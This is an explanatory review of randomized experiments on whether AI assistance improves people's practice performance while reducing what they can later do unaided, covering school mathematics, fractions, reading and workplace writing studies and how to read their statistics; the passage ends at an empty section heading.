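# Field experiments on whether AI assistance improves task performance but harms learning

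## What the experiments measure and why output is not learning

Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, researchers have run many randomized experiments on how AI assistance affects people's own abilities. In a typical experiment, some participants practise a task with an AI assistant, and then everyone takes a test without it. The participants have been school pupils, undergraduates, programmers, lawyers and paid online volunteers. Researchers want to know what people who do better work with AI can later do on their own.

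The results so far conflict. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people who solved fraction problems online with a chatbot then did worse alone than people who had practised without one. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with a general chatbot, with no teaching restrictions added, scored higher than their classmates on tests without AI, both immediately and a week later. Comparing such results requires some knowledge of how the experiments work.

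Assisted performance is how well someone does a task while AI is available, and unaided performance is how well the same person does a comparable task without it. Learning is a lasting change in what a person knows or can do. Researchers can't observe learning directly, so they infer it from unaided performance, preferably after a delay.

### Performance during practice and learning

Psychologists separated performance from learning long before chatbots existed. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed decades of experiments on the difference in *Learning Versus Performance*. They use "performance" for what can be measured during or just after practice, which fluctuates, and "learning" for the relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use in new situations. Practice scores can rise with little learning, and some ways of practising raise those scores while reducing what people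 retain.

In one mathematics experiment in the review, students learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. Some worked through four problems on one solid before moving to the next, while others did the problems in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group solved more a week later. A plausible reason is that by the third consecutive problem on the same solid, a student already knows which formula to use and so doesn't practise choosing one.

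Research on physical guidance is perhaps a closer parallel to AI help. In a 1968 experiment, learners used a joystick to follow a moving target, and some had another person guide their movements. The guided learners did better during training and on tests soon afterwards, but six weeks later they did worse than the unguided learners and had retained no more than people who had only watched.

When students are tested can also reverse a result. Students who read a passage twice recalled more of it after five minutes than students who read it once and then tried to recall it. After two days, and again after a week, the students who had tried to recall it remembered more, even though nobody had corrected their attempts. Part of Soderstrom and Bjork's explanation for such findings is that recalling something improves later recall more than seeing it again does.

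Not all difficulty helps people learn. Greengrass (2026) points out in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that duplicated information and badly designed screens also take mental effort, and that removing this effort does not harm learning. AI can remove useless effort, such as hunting for a definition, as well as effort that teaches, which is one reason AI could either help or harm learning in the experiments.

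People's own reports are not a reliable measure of learning. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students judged cramming study into one block to be more effective than spreading it out, despite a century of evidence to the contrary. Scores achieved with AI can also be misleading. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults solved ordering puzzles online before, during and after a period in which some could ask a simulated AI for the position of an object. The researchers used scores from the middle period to predict each person's final unaided score. On average, the predictions were too high by 0.22 correct placements a minute for people who had used the AI, and too low by 0.15 for people who had not. These errors are modest compared with scores of three to four placements a minute, but anyone judging the participants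 by their scores from the middle period would have overrated the AI users.

### Offloading, deskilling and failure to acquire a skill

The usual explanation for such a gap is cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as using physical action to reduce a task's mental demands. Examples include setting a phone reminder and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. Asking a chatbot for an answer also fits the definition. Offloading is often sensible, but it threatens learning when a person hands over the part of the task that would have built the skill.

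Using AI could harm a person's skills in two ways. The first is deskilling, the loss of a skill the person already had. The second, which medical writers call "never-skilling", is failing to acquire a skill because AI did the practice that would have built it. *AI In Dental Education* (2026), a commentary on training dentists, places never-skilling in the formative years and deskilling in experienced clinicians.

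Deskilling can only appear in people who had the skill at the start, and it probably takes a good deal of AI use. A half-hour experiment with novices can show that they failed to learn something, but it provides very little evidence about whether AI use will make an experienced surgeon or programmer worse.

### The basic design

Contractor and Reyes ran all four stages of the basic design in person, with 211 undergraduates:

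1. **Baseline test.** Each student answered five questions on a topic such as gene editing, without any help.
2. **Practice.** Students had up to 35 minutes to study the topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without.
3. **Unaided test.** Everyone answered five new questions with no AI, notes or internet.
4. **Delayed unaided test.** About a week later everyone took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI. This is a retention test.

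The questions in the later stages have to be new. Otherwise a participant could score well by remembering an answer the AI supplied.

The experiments randomly assign who practises with AI because people who choose to use it may differ from those who do not in ability, motivation or time pressure, and any of these could produce a difference in scores. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, participants who asked for AI help ended at 3.42 correct placements a minute and those who did not at 3.86, but participants chose whether to ask. The researchers randomly assigned only whether help was available and what it cost. Between those assigned groups, people with no AI improved by 1.95 placements a minute and people with cheap AI by 1.32, a gap that chance could fairly easily produce in a sample this small.

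Comparing the same people before and after AI arrives has a different weakness. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) discusses a study of colonoscopies at several medical centres. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The drop is worrying, but patients, staff or workloads may have changed over the same months, and the study had no randomly chosen group of doctors who carried on without AI.

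The evidence comes from randomized experiments in three kinds of setting. A field experiment takes place where people ordinarily study or work, as in a trial in Turkish high-school mathematics classes. A laboratory experiment brings people into a controlled room, as when Contractor and Reyes had staff watch for forbidden AI use. An online experiment recruits people through a website. Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 participants this way, but the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and in the first experiment pay did not depend on correct answers. Field experiments have the most realistic stakes and the least control over what participants do at home.

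### Reading the numbers

An invented example shows how researchers get from test scores to a claim about learning. Ten people take a baseline test marked out of 100. Five then practise without AI. The other five are offered AI for their practice, and one of them declines it. For simplicity, the two groups have identical baseline scores, so each row of the table holds one person from each group.

| Baseline score | Unaided test after practice without AI | Offered AI: used it? | Offered AI: unaided test |
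|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | yes | 55 |
| 50 | 60 | yes | 55 |
| 60 | 70 | yes | 65 |
| 70 | 80 | yes | 75 |
| 70 | 80 | no | 80 |
| **Mean: 60** | **70** | **4 of 5** | **66** |

Suppose also that during practice the group with AI averaged 85 and the group without it averaged 65. That 20-point gap is the gain in assisted performance, and a manager who looked only at finished work would see only that gain.

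The group that had AI averaged 85 with it and 66 without it. This 19-point drop does not show that AI harmed learning, because people do worse when they lose a useful tool, however much they have learned. Trattner calls the immediate difference between working with and without the tool "tool-removal cost" and warns that it does not measure skill loss. The relevant comparison for learning is between the two groups' mean scores on the same unaided test, which were 66 for the group that had AI and 70 for the group that did not, a difference of −4 points.

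Both groups improved on their baseline of 60, so neither lost skill, but the group that practiced with AI learned less than the group that practiced without it. Trattner recommends adding a group that does no practice. If that group stayed at 60, AI-assisted practice would be better than no practice but worse than practice without AI, and reporting only one of these comparisons would be misleading.

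A four-point difference may be large on one test and trivial on another, so researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of scores. In the group without AI, the scores lie 10, 10, 0, 10 and 10 points from their mean. The squares of those distances add up to 400. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of people, gives 100, and the square root is an SD of 10. The effect is −4 ÷ 10, or −0.4 SD.

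Converting percentage points to standard deviations (SDs) can change how a result looks. Contractor and Reyes report a gain of 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) on the immediate test and 3.9 points (0.21 SD) a week later. The gain shrank by nearly half in points but by only a quarter in SDs, because scores on the later test were less spread out.

The estimate of −4 could be due to chance. With five people in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −20 to +12, so the invented experiment is compatible with either a large harm or a large benefit. With 500 people in each group and the same spread, the interval would run from about −5.3 to −2.7.

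The −4 points compare everyone offered AI, including the person who declined it, with everyone not offered it. Statisticians call this effect of access the intention-to-treat effect. It is the right number for a school deciding whether to allow a chatbot.

Someone who wants to know what using the AI does might drop the person who declined, or move that person to the other group. The four users average 62.5 and the six non-users 71.7, a gap of about 9 points. That is too big, since the person who declined was one of the strongest to begin with. A better estimate keeps the random groups intact:

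effect of use = effect of access ÷ (share using AI among those offered it − share using AI among those not offered it)

Here that gives −4 ÷ (0.8 − 0), or −5 points, which is how far each AI user in the table falls behind the matching person without AI. The calculation assumes that being offered AI has no effect on people who don't use it. Take-up of 80% is realistic, since about 70% of the students whom Contractor and Reyes allowed to use AI did so.

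**Randomizing classes.** Schools often cannot give AI to some pupils in a class and not others, so researchers assign whole classes, which is called cluster randomization. If the ten invented people were two classes of five, the result would be nearly worthless, because one class might have the better teacher. Adding classes reduces this problem, but pupils in the same class resemble each other, so each extra pupil adds less information than an unrelated pupil would. For classes of *m* pupils, the effective sample size is the number of pupils divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If ρ is 0.2, an experiment with twenty classes of five has a divisor of 1.8, so its 100 pupils provide about as much information as 56 pupils assigned individually.

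Contractor and Reyes also assigned AI by room, giving it to one of two computer labs in each time slot, but they had first placed students in the labs at random. Students in the same lab shared a proctor for an hour, whereas students in a school class may have shared a teacher for months.

### Why early productivity experiments could not answer the question

The best-known early experiment on AI at work did not include a later task without AI, which it would have needed to measure learning. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave professionals such as marketers and consultants two writing tasks. No one was offered ChatGPT for the first, and a random half could use it for the second. According to the published figures reported by MIT News in *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*,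 access cut the time by 40% and raised the graders' ratings by 18% among 453 participants.

The experiment in Noy and Zhang's working paper had no third task with ChatGPT taken away, so it did not test whether participants' own skill had changed. Of the participants with access, 68% reported handing in ChatGPT's first output unedited. Their grades were no higher than those the graders gave to raw ChatGPT text. The higher ratings with ChatGPT therefore mostly measured what ChatGPT could write. Two weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they were using ChatGPT in their jobs, and 33% of those who had been offered it were, against 18% of the others.

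Noy and Zhang set out to measure productivity, so their experiment did not need to test people after taking the tool away. Later researchers did run such tests. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, cite work on short workplace texts and on consultants doing data science in which the improvement did not last once people lost access to AI. Losing a gain is different from harm, which requires people to end up worse at the task than if they had practiced without AI.

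### Why AI safety researchers care

Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment on programmers learning an unfamiliar code library, with the supervision of AI in mind. People often review and test AI-written code before anyone relies on it, and the quality of that check is limited by how well the reviewer can read the code and notice errors. Shen and Tamkin argue that as AI systems become more capable, supervising them gets harder if people understand code less well.

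Much of the ability to judge code comes from practice. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) suggests that this is probably how they became better at debugging. An assistant that prevents errors also removes the practice in finding them. A firm could then get more code from its junior staff while training fewer people who can tell whether the code is right, and its output figures would not reveal the shortage. However, these tests may not fully measure the skills needed to evaluate AI's work, and the paper cautions that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict skill in the longer run.

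## Comparing practice with and without AI in school mathematics

Whether practice with AI appears to teach less depends on what researchers compare it with and what they test afterwards, as a field experiment in Turkish high-school mathematics classes shows. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues first reported the experiment in a 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which PNAS published in 2025 under the narrower title *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did better than students without AI during practice but worse on the exam. A second chatbot, which withheld answers, raised practice scores far more, and the students who used it did about as well on the exam as students without AI.

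### Three groups and a matched exam

The experiment took place in autumn 2023 in about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 at one large school. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied. Students then worked on practice problems and finally took a written exam without books, notes or laptops.

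Only the practice period differed between the groups:

- **No AI.** Students had their textbook and course notes, and no devices.
- **GPT Base.** Students also had a laptop with a chat window connected to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Hidden instructions gave GPT-4 the problem and told it to tutor the student and to follow the student's requests. Nothing prevented it from giving the answer, so this was close to an off-the-shelf chatbot.
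- **GPT Tutor.** The window and the model were the same, but the instructions told GPT-4 to ask what the student had tried, to reveal as little as possible at first and never to give the full solution. Teachers supplied the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes students were likely to make and advice on how to respond to them.

For each exam problem, the teachers had written a practice problem that used the same ideas. One practice problem for 11th-graders asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Parallel lines have the same slope, here 2/3, so the answer is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. Students who worked this out themselves practised reading a slope off an equation and building a line from a slope and a point, while students who copied the answer from a chat window did not. The exam then asked for the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. This takes the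 same two steps, plus remembering that the slopes of perpendicular lines multiply to −1, and gives y = −2x.

This matching makes the exam sensitive to what students learned during practice. An end-of-year exam would mostly have covered material outside the four sessions, so an effect of the same size on the practised topics would have been much harder to detect.

The school had already placed students in its ordinary classes at random. The researchers then assigned whole classes to the three groups, using a program that balanced the groups and kept overlapping lessons within the 52 available laptops. They excluded the honours classes from the main analysis because the school had not filled those at random. This left 839 students: 320 without AI, 242 with GPT Base and 277 with GPT Tutor. They came from only about 43 classes, so the results are less certain than if the researchers had assigned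 839 students individually. Graders from outside the school marked the work.

Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades, which gave students a reason to try on the exam but also to copy during practice. Contractor and Reyes argue that before AI, even students who cared only about grades had to learn something to earn them, and that such students now have more reason to hand the work to a chatbot. Graded homework creates the same incentive to copy, so the experiment was realistic in this respect, but a school that did not grade practice might see less harm.

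In five class sessions, the planned AI practice did not happen, for reasons such as laptops arriving late. The researchers still counted those classes in their assigned groups, so their estimates measure the effect of access to AI. Leaving out those sessions made almost no difference to the estimates.

### Why "17% worse" and "0.19 SD" are the same result

Scores in the table are out of 100. The score for each AI group is the no-AI average plus that group's estimated effect, adjusted for students' previous grades, teacher, grader, grade level and session.

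| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Difference from no AI | | +13.7 (+48%) | +36.1 (+127%) |
| Exam score | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| Difference from no AI | | −5.4 (−17%) | −0.4 (−1%) |
| Exam difference in SDs | | −0.19 | −0.01 |

GPT Base lowered students' exam scores by 5.4 marks. This is 17% of the no-AI group's average of 32.1, and the paper's abstract reports the effect as that percentage. Dividing 5.4 by the SD of the no-AI group's exam scores, 27.7, gives 0.19 SD, which Contractor and Reyes use to compare this experiment with others.

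Scoring "17% worse" meant losing 5.4 marks out of 100, not 17, because the percentage is relative to the average score of students without AI. The percentage therefore depends on how hard the exam was. If those students had averaged 80, the same loss would have been 7%, while the effect in SDs would have stayed the same as long as the scores were equally spread out.

The 127% gain in practice scores looks so large partly because the students without AI scored so low. GPT Base raised practice scores by 0.48 standard deviations, and GPT Tutor raised them by 1.26. These effects are still large, but they are effects on performance with AI assistance.

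Donohue and Christensen (2024) simulated the experiment in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a student project that shares the working paper's main title. The simulation adds no evidence about students, because they generated the scores from the published results. In a 2026 update, however, they reran the main analysis on the real data, which the experiment's researchers had released, and got the same estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the exam loss with GPT Base runs from 1.0 to 9.8 marks, or roughly 3% to 31%.

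The size of the loss also depends on the analysis, and 17% is one of several estimates. The simple comparison of group averages that the researchers originally registered gives a loss of 3.5 marks, or 11%. Other versions, which add the honours classes or control for survey answers, give losses of 4.1 to 6.9 marks.

The estimated loss may be too large. With the published standard error of 2.2 marks, an experiment like this would have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss only if the loss were about 6 marks or more. When an experiment has a limited chance of detecting an effect, statistically significant results tend to overstate it. Donohue and Christensen's own power calculation puts the threshold at nearly 9 marks, even if students in the same class resemble each other only slightly. However, their formula leaves out the adjustment for previous grades, which removes a lot of noise.

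For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from a loss of 3.1 marks to a gain of 2.2 (−0.11 to +0.08 SD), so the tutor avoided most or all of the harm. Students more than doubled their practice scores with it but did no better on the exam than students who had used a textbook.

One possible reason for the gap is that students could use GPT Tutor to check an answer, revise it until it was marked correct, and get the next step if they were stuck. This help raises worksheet scores, but students did not have it on the exam.

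No group skipped the practice period, so the exam results cannot show whether practising with GPT Base taught students less than a textbook did or taught them nothing. Students also took no test at the start of each session, so the lower exam scores are not evidence of deskilling.

### Did students copy the answers?

GPT Base could have harmed learning by teaching students wrong methods, or by doing work that they needed to do themselves. Comparing it with GPT Tutor cannot separate these explanations, because GPT Tutor both had the correct solutions and withheld them from students. A fourth group, with a chatbot that had the solutions and gave them out freely, would have helped separate them. Bastani and colleagues looked for other evidence in GPT Base's errors and the students' messages.

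The researchers first asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies, and in 8% it used the right method but made an arithmetic error.

Students' practice scores followed these errors closely. On a problem that GPT-4 always got right, the estimated gain from GPT Base was 36 marks out of 100, about as large as the gain from GPT Tutor. On a problem where GPT-4 always used a wrong method, students with GPT Base scored about 9 marks lower than students with only a textbook. GPT-4's arithmetic slips lowered their scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although a high-school student should find a slip easier to catch. The students seem to have been copying the solutions, since careful readers would have caught more of the slips.

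If wrong explanations had misled students, the exam loss should have been larger on problems where GPT-4 tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. The researchers found little sign of this for wrong methods. The estimated loss was 3 marks larger (standard error 4) when GPT-4 always used a wrong method on the practice problem than when it never did. For arithmetic slips, the difference was 10 marks (standard error about 6), which is weak evidence that some errors carried over.

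This test is not very precise, because the standard error of 4 marks is nearly as large as the whole average loss. On problems that GPT-4 always got right, the estimated loss was 3.5 marks, which fits the copying explanation, but the true loss there could be zero. The evidence suggests that GPT-4's errors were not the main cause, though they may have contributed.

The message logs are more direct evidence. The researchers categorized each student's first message about each problem. In the first session with GPT Base, 38% of these messages repeated the text of the question, which the chatbot already had, and 29% asked for the answer. By the fourth session, 26% repeated the question and 36% asked for the answer. Requests for help never made up more than 15%.

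Students with GPT Tutor began similarly, with 31% of first messages repeating the question. By the fourth session, they most often opened with an attempted answer (24%), followed by a request for help (22%). They also sent more messages per problem and spent about two minutes longer in the chat than the GPT Base students, who averaged 15.5 minutes.

The logs show what students asked for but not how they used the replies, and a student who asked for an answer may still have studied the working. But together with the practice scores, which rose and fell with the chatbot's accuracy, the logs make copying the best available explanation for the loss. The laptops are unlikely to have caused it, because the GPT Tutor students also had them and showed no comparable loss.

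With GPT Base, students whose previous grades were in the lower half gained about 18 marks in practice, while those in the upper half gained about 10. Both chatbots narrowed the spread of practice scores within classes, but neither had a detectable effect on the spread of exam scores. The worksheets would therefore have given a teacher the false impression that weaker students were catching up.

### What students believed they had learned

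After each exam, students answered a short survey about how much they had learned and how well they had done. Students who had practiced with GPT Base scored lower than those who had practiced without AI, but did not rate their learning or exam performance detectably lower. Students who had practiced with GPT Tutor scored about the same as those without AI, but rated their exam performance higher and the practice period as more useful.

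The question about exam performance included the options "above average" and "average". Because everyone in a class had the same chatbot, students who compared themselves with classmates would not have noticed that the whole class had done worse. The question about learning avoided this problem, since its options ran from "a great deal" to "nothing at all", but students with GPT Base did not report a detectable difference there either.

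The survey also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up for the chatbot's help. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used GPT Base offered about 2.2 minutes more and those who had used GPT Tutor about 3.7 minutes more. These offers may have been reasonable, because a chatbot would have raised their exam scores, but they show that demand for a tool is a poor guide to whether students learn from it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, even high-achieving students were too optimistic about what they had learned.

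### Objections, replies and later evidence

**The model was poor by current standards.** GPT-4 got about half of these problems wrong, and models in 2026 rarely fail at school mathematics. A repeat of the experiment would probably find a larger practice gain from plain chat. The effect on exam scores is harder to predict. If copying caused the lower exam scores, a more accurate chatbot would not help, and might make things worse by giving students even less reason to check its work. But some students do read the explanations, and better ones could teach them more.

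The researchers answer this objection with their error analysis, which points to copying as the main cause. They also argued that ChatGPT differs from calculators and other earlier tools partly because it is so unreliable. That argument is weaker now that models are much more reliable on problems like these, although people who rely on AI for harder work still need to be able to check it.

**The experiment was short, and students took the exam in the same lesson, straight after practice.** Four sessions are too few to show much about the effects of years of use. The researchers did not test students again later, so the loss could have faded within a week or grown. Co-author Alp Sungu acknowledged this limitation in an interview with the psychology news site PsyPost, saying that "much more work is needed" on long-term learning (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math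 learning by acting as a crutch*). He also said that he had not expected AI to harm learning.

The experiment took place in one school, where more than three-quarters of the students had two parents with college degrees and about 62% had a private tutor. Chatbots were also new in 2023, and students may have learned to use them better since. Donohue and Christensen checked whether GPT Base harmed learning less among students who had already used ChatGPT, and found no difference. But students filled in the survey over the course of the semester, so some may have counted their use of GPT Base as earlier ChatGPT use, which weakens the check. Bastani and colleagues had planned the same comparison and dropped it for this reason.

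Some evidence suggests that students elsewhere behave similarly. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online learning platform owned by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to work on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, the time spent learning on the word problems fell by 31.3% among high-school students and 26.9% among college students. They detected no change among fifth-graders. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, and less time on a problem does not prove copying, but the pattern is what one would expect if many students outside Turkey were also asking for the answer.

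No one has closely repeated the GPT Base experiment. Of the 14 earlier experiments that Contractor and Reyes collected, only one other tested mathematics, and it used a tutor-style AI. The nearest match is the short online fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, which also found harm. In a university course on mathematical proof, *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) found that earlier access to a chatbot raised homework scores but made no significant difference to midterm exam scores. Other studies have therefore also found a gap between assisted and unaided performance, but the evidence of harm to school students comes largely from one experiment.

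**Can a better tutor do more than avoid harm?** Sungu told Dolan that his team had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions, and that it would be wrong to conclude that well-designed AI cannot improve learning. He and other researchers have since tested a more elaborate tutor with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee, in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026). All the students used the same practice website, which had videos, feedback and worked solutions. A random half also had an AI tutor designed to withhold direct answers. All the students took a test about a week later.

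This design fixes several weaknesses of the Turkish experiment. The researchers randomized individual students and tested them after a delay, and students with and without AI used the same website. The design also answers a narrower question, whether AI adds anything to a good practice website. The test covered both practised and unpractised material, so the researchers could check whether any gain came from the practice.

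Students with the tutor completed about one question fewer on the first exercise and spent about 1.6 minutes longer on each question. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right. The most encouraging test result came from students who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among these students, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the question that matched their first exercise, but no higher on the equivalent question about material they had not practised. The gain was only marginally significant, although about as large as the benefit of the practice itself.

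Oreopoulos and colleagues also suggest that students may have disengaged once they realized GPT Tutor would not give them the answers, which would explain why it had not raised exam scores. The Turkish logs are evidence against this, since students sent GPT Tutor more messages as the sessions went on. It seems more likely that students were engaged in getting the worksheet right, which GPT Tutor made much easier, and that this taught them about as much as working from the textbook.

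## Keeping the groups comparable when the AI is taken away

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of an experiment, but researchers compare them at the end, on the unaided test. By then the groups may differ for reasons other than learning. The researchers may have excluded more people from one group than from the other, and one group has just lost a useful tool. Liu and colleagues noticed both problems in the first of their three online experiments and changed the second to address them.

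### The fractions test

For the first experiment, Liu and colleagues recruited 354 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned 191 to practise with AI and 163 to practise without it. Everyone got the same 12 fraction problems, which progressed from one-step problems such as 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step problems. If someone gave a wrong answer, the correct solution appeared on the screen.

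The AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After the twelfth problem the sidebar disappeared without warning, although the instructions had mentioned that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems. Both groups then did the same three test problems without AI.

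One test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was also the fifth practice problem, so both groups had seen it a few minutes earlier. Most people in the control group had either worked it out or seen the solution after a mistake, while some of the AI group had probably only copied the answer, 11/20. A third of the test therefore partly measured memory of a particular problem. The second fractions experiment had the same overlap.

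Participants could also skip any problem. Their pay was fixed and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence, or little willingness to keep working at something difficult. On the test, the AI group solved 57% of the problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

### How AI helped weak participants pass the screen

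Liu and colleagues wanted to study people who could do basic fractions. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group could pass this screen by copying answers. The researchers excluded 6 of the 191 people in the AI group (3%) and 41 of the 163 controls (25%), so they were comparing nearly everyone in the AI group with roughly the strongest three-quarters of the control group.

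Their numbers give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Since assignment was random, about 25% of the AI group, or 48 people, would probably have failed the screen if they had practised without AI. Only 6 did fail, so the 185 AI participants in the analysis included about 42 people whose counterparts in the control group were gone. No one can tell which 42 they were, but their possible test scores lead to very different conclusions:

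| If the 42 extra people solved, on average | The other 143 must have solved | Gap from the controls' 73% |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three test problems | 74% | none |
| one of the three | 64% | 9 points |
| as many as everyone else in the AI group | 57% | 16 points |

People who cannot solve 3 of 12 practice problems are unlikely to do well on the test, so the true gap was probably well below 16 points. By itself, the first experiment is weak evidence of harm. Analysing all 354 people would have kept the randomly assigned groups intact, but it would also have included some people who could not do fractions or were not paying attention.

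For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 667 new people and gave them a pretest of three one-step fraction problems before telling them which group they were in, so AI could not affect the pretest scores. They excluded people who solved none of the three or failed the attention check, which this time removed 41 people from each group. The table also includes the third experiment, on reading, and lists the AI group's figure first in each pair.

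| | First fractions experiment | Second fractions experiment | Reading experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 191 and 163 | 349 and 318 | 104 and 97 |
| People excluded | 6 and 41 | 41 and 41 | 19 and 14 |
| Test problems solved | 57% and 73% | 71% and 77% | 76% and 89% |
| Difference in solving | −0.42 SD | −0.19 SD | −0.42 SD |
| Test problems skipped | 20% and 11% | 10% and 7% | 8% and 1% |
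| Difference in skipping | +0.25 SD | +0.10 SD | +0.42 SD |

With the better screen, the estimated effect on solving fractions shrank from −0.42 to −0.19 SD (95% confidence interval −0.36 to −0.03), and the overall difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The screen probably explains much of the change, but the researchers also changed the instructions and gave the control group a sidebar, and chance alone could produce a difference of this size between two experiments. Anyone averaging results across studies should still give more weight to the second estimate.

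Liu and colleagues also checked whether weak participants could explain the remaining gap. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, the AI group solved 78% of the test problems and the control group solved 85%. This gap is about as large as in the full sample, so the result does not seem to depend on people who struggled with fractions from the start.

Even with a fair pretest, the groups can end up different if people quit partway through. Across the three experiments, Liu and colleagues list 644 people in the AI groups and 578 in the control groups. If each person had an equal chance of being in either group, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. The imbalance may well be chance, but it could also arise if more people gave up when they had to do the fractions themselves. Experimenters can settle this by reporting how many people in each group started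 and how many finished.

### What a skipped problem measures

Liu and colleagues counted a skipped problem as unsolved, so their main result combines people who tried and failed with people who did not try. Based on the published averages, skipping accounts for roughly half of the AI group's apparent loss of ability. In the first fractions experiment, the group's deficit consisted of about nine points of extra skips and seven points of extra wrong answers. In the second, the deficit was six points, with about three from each.

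Skipping doesn't measure motivation alone either. Liu and colleagues describe it as independent of ability, which seems too strong, because someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions has a good reason to skip the problem. If practising without AI made the control participants better at fractions, they would skip less even if both groups were equally willing to work.

An open online follow-up, *Persistence Study Results*, reuses the fraction problems and measures accuracy only on the problems people answer. Its creator calls it a demonstration, not a serious replication. This scoring separates skips from errors, but it can overstate the accuracy of people who skip problems they would have got wrong. It is safest to report the shares of problems solved, wrong and skipped. The follow-up also counts how many optional bonus problems people try. Half of the participants first do a short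 exercise about learning from mistakes. If that exercise reduced the gap between people with and without AI, motivation would be a more likely cause of the gap.

### Other explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation is that the AI group got less practice, since someone who copies twelve answers adds very few fractions themselves. This would still be a real drawback of using AI, but it would mean that AI replaced useful practice rather than damaging an ability people already had. As in the Turkish experiment, no group went without practice, so the fractions results cannot show which of these happened.

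The result of the reading experiment is harder to explain by a lack of practice. In each problem, participants were given two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and had to work out how the second author would respond to the first. After one pretest question, they did five of these problems, either with GPT-5 or, in the control group, without it, and then three test problems alone. Adults probably don't become much better readers over five questions, yet the AI group's solve rate on the test problems was 13 percentage points lower than the control group's. The researchers also counted an answer as a skip if it came in under five seconds, which is too fast to have read the texts. Some of the gap may have come from the control group getting used to the question format, but lower effort in the AI group seems more likely to explain most of it.

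People may have made less effort because they were annoyed at losing a tool that had been doing the work. flyingpenguin's *Skinner’s AI*, a critical blog post, argues that the experiments demonstrate withdrawal, because people responded less once a reliable reward stopped. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar themselves. After getting answers in seconds, they argue, people may expect tasks to be quick, so working unaided feels harder than it otherwise would. They also suggest that people who never work through problems alone do not find out what they are capable of. The experiments did not test either idea.

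The control group's sidebar was meant to make the loss more equal between groups. In the first experiment, only the AI group saw part of the screen disappear before the test. In the second, the control group had a panel with worked solutions to the three pretest problems, which disappeared at the same point. In the reading experiment, the panel contained general test-taking tips. This rules out the layout change as an explanation, but losing three worked examples is a much smaller loss than losing an AI that answers every question. A control group that practised with a calculator and then lost it would better test whether the effect is specific to AI.

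The worked solutions may also have made the controls' practice more effective. Everyone had seen them during the pretest, but only the controls could look back at the rule for dividing fractions when they got stuck. The second experiment therefore comes closer to comparing AI with a page of notes than to comparing AI with no help.

In all three experiments, the researchers told participants that their pay did not depend on how many problems they got right. Without that incentive, people could also stop trying because the work felt slightly more tedious. Students taking an exam or programmers fixing a fault have more reason to continue, so they may not skip problems at the same rates. Paying participants for each correct test answer would help show how much of the gap comes from ability.

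These explanations are hard to separate because the test began as soon as the AI disappeared. The controls had just spent several minutes doing fractions by hand, while many in the AI group had not. If the test were given the next day, neither group would have just practiced, and any irritation about the missing sidebar would probably have faded, so a remaining gap would be much better evidence of a difference in learning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They also warn that daily AI use could erode people's abilities over months or years, but a 15-minute experiment cannot test that hypothesis.

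### Short experiments with games and puzzles

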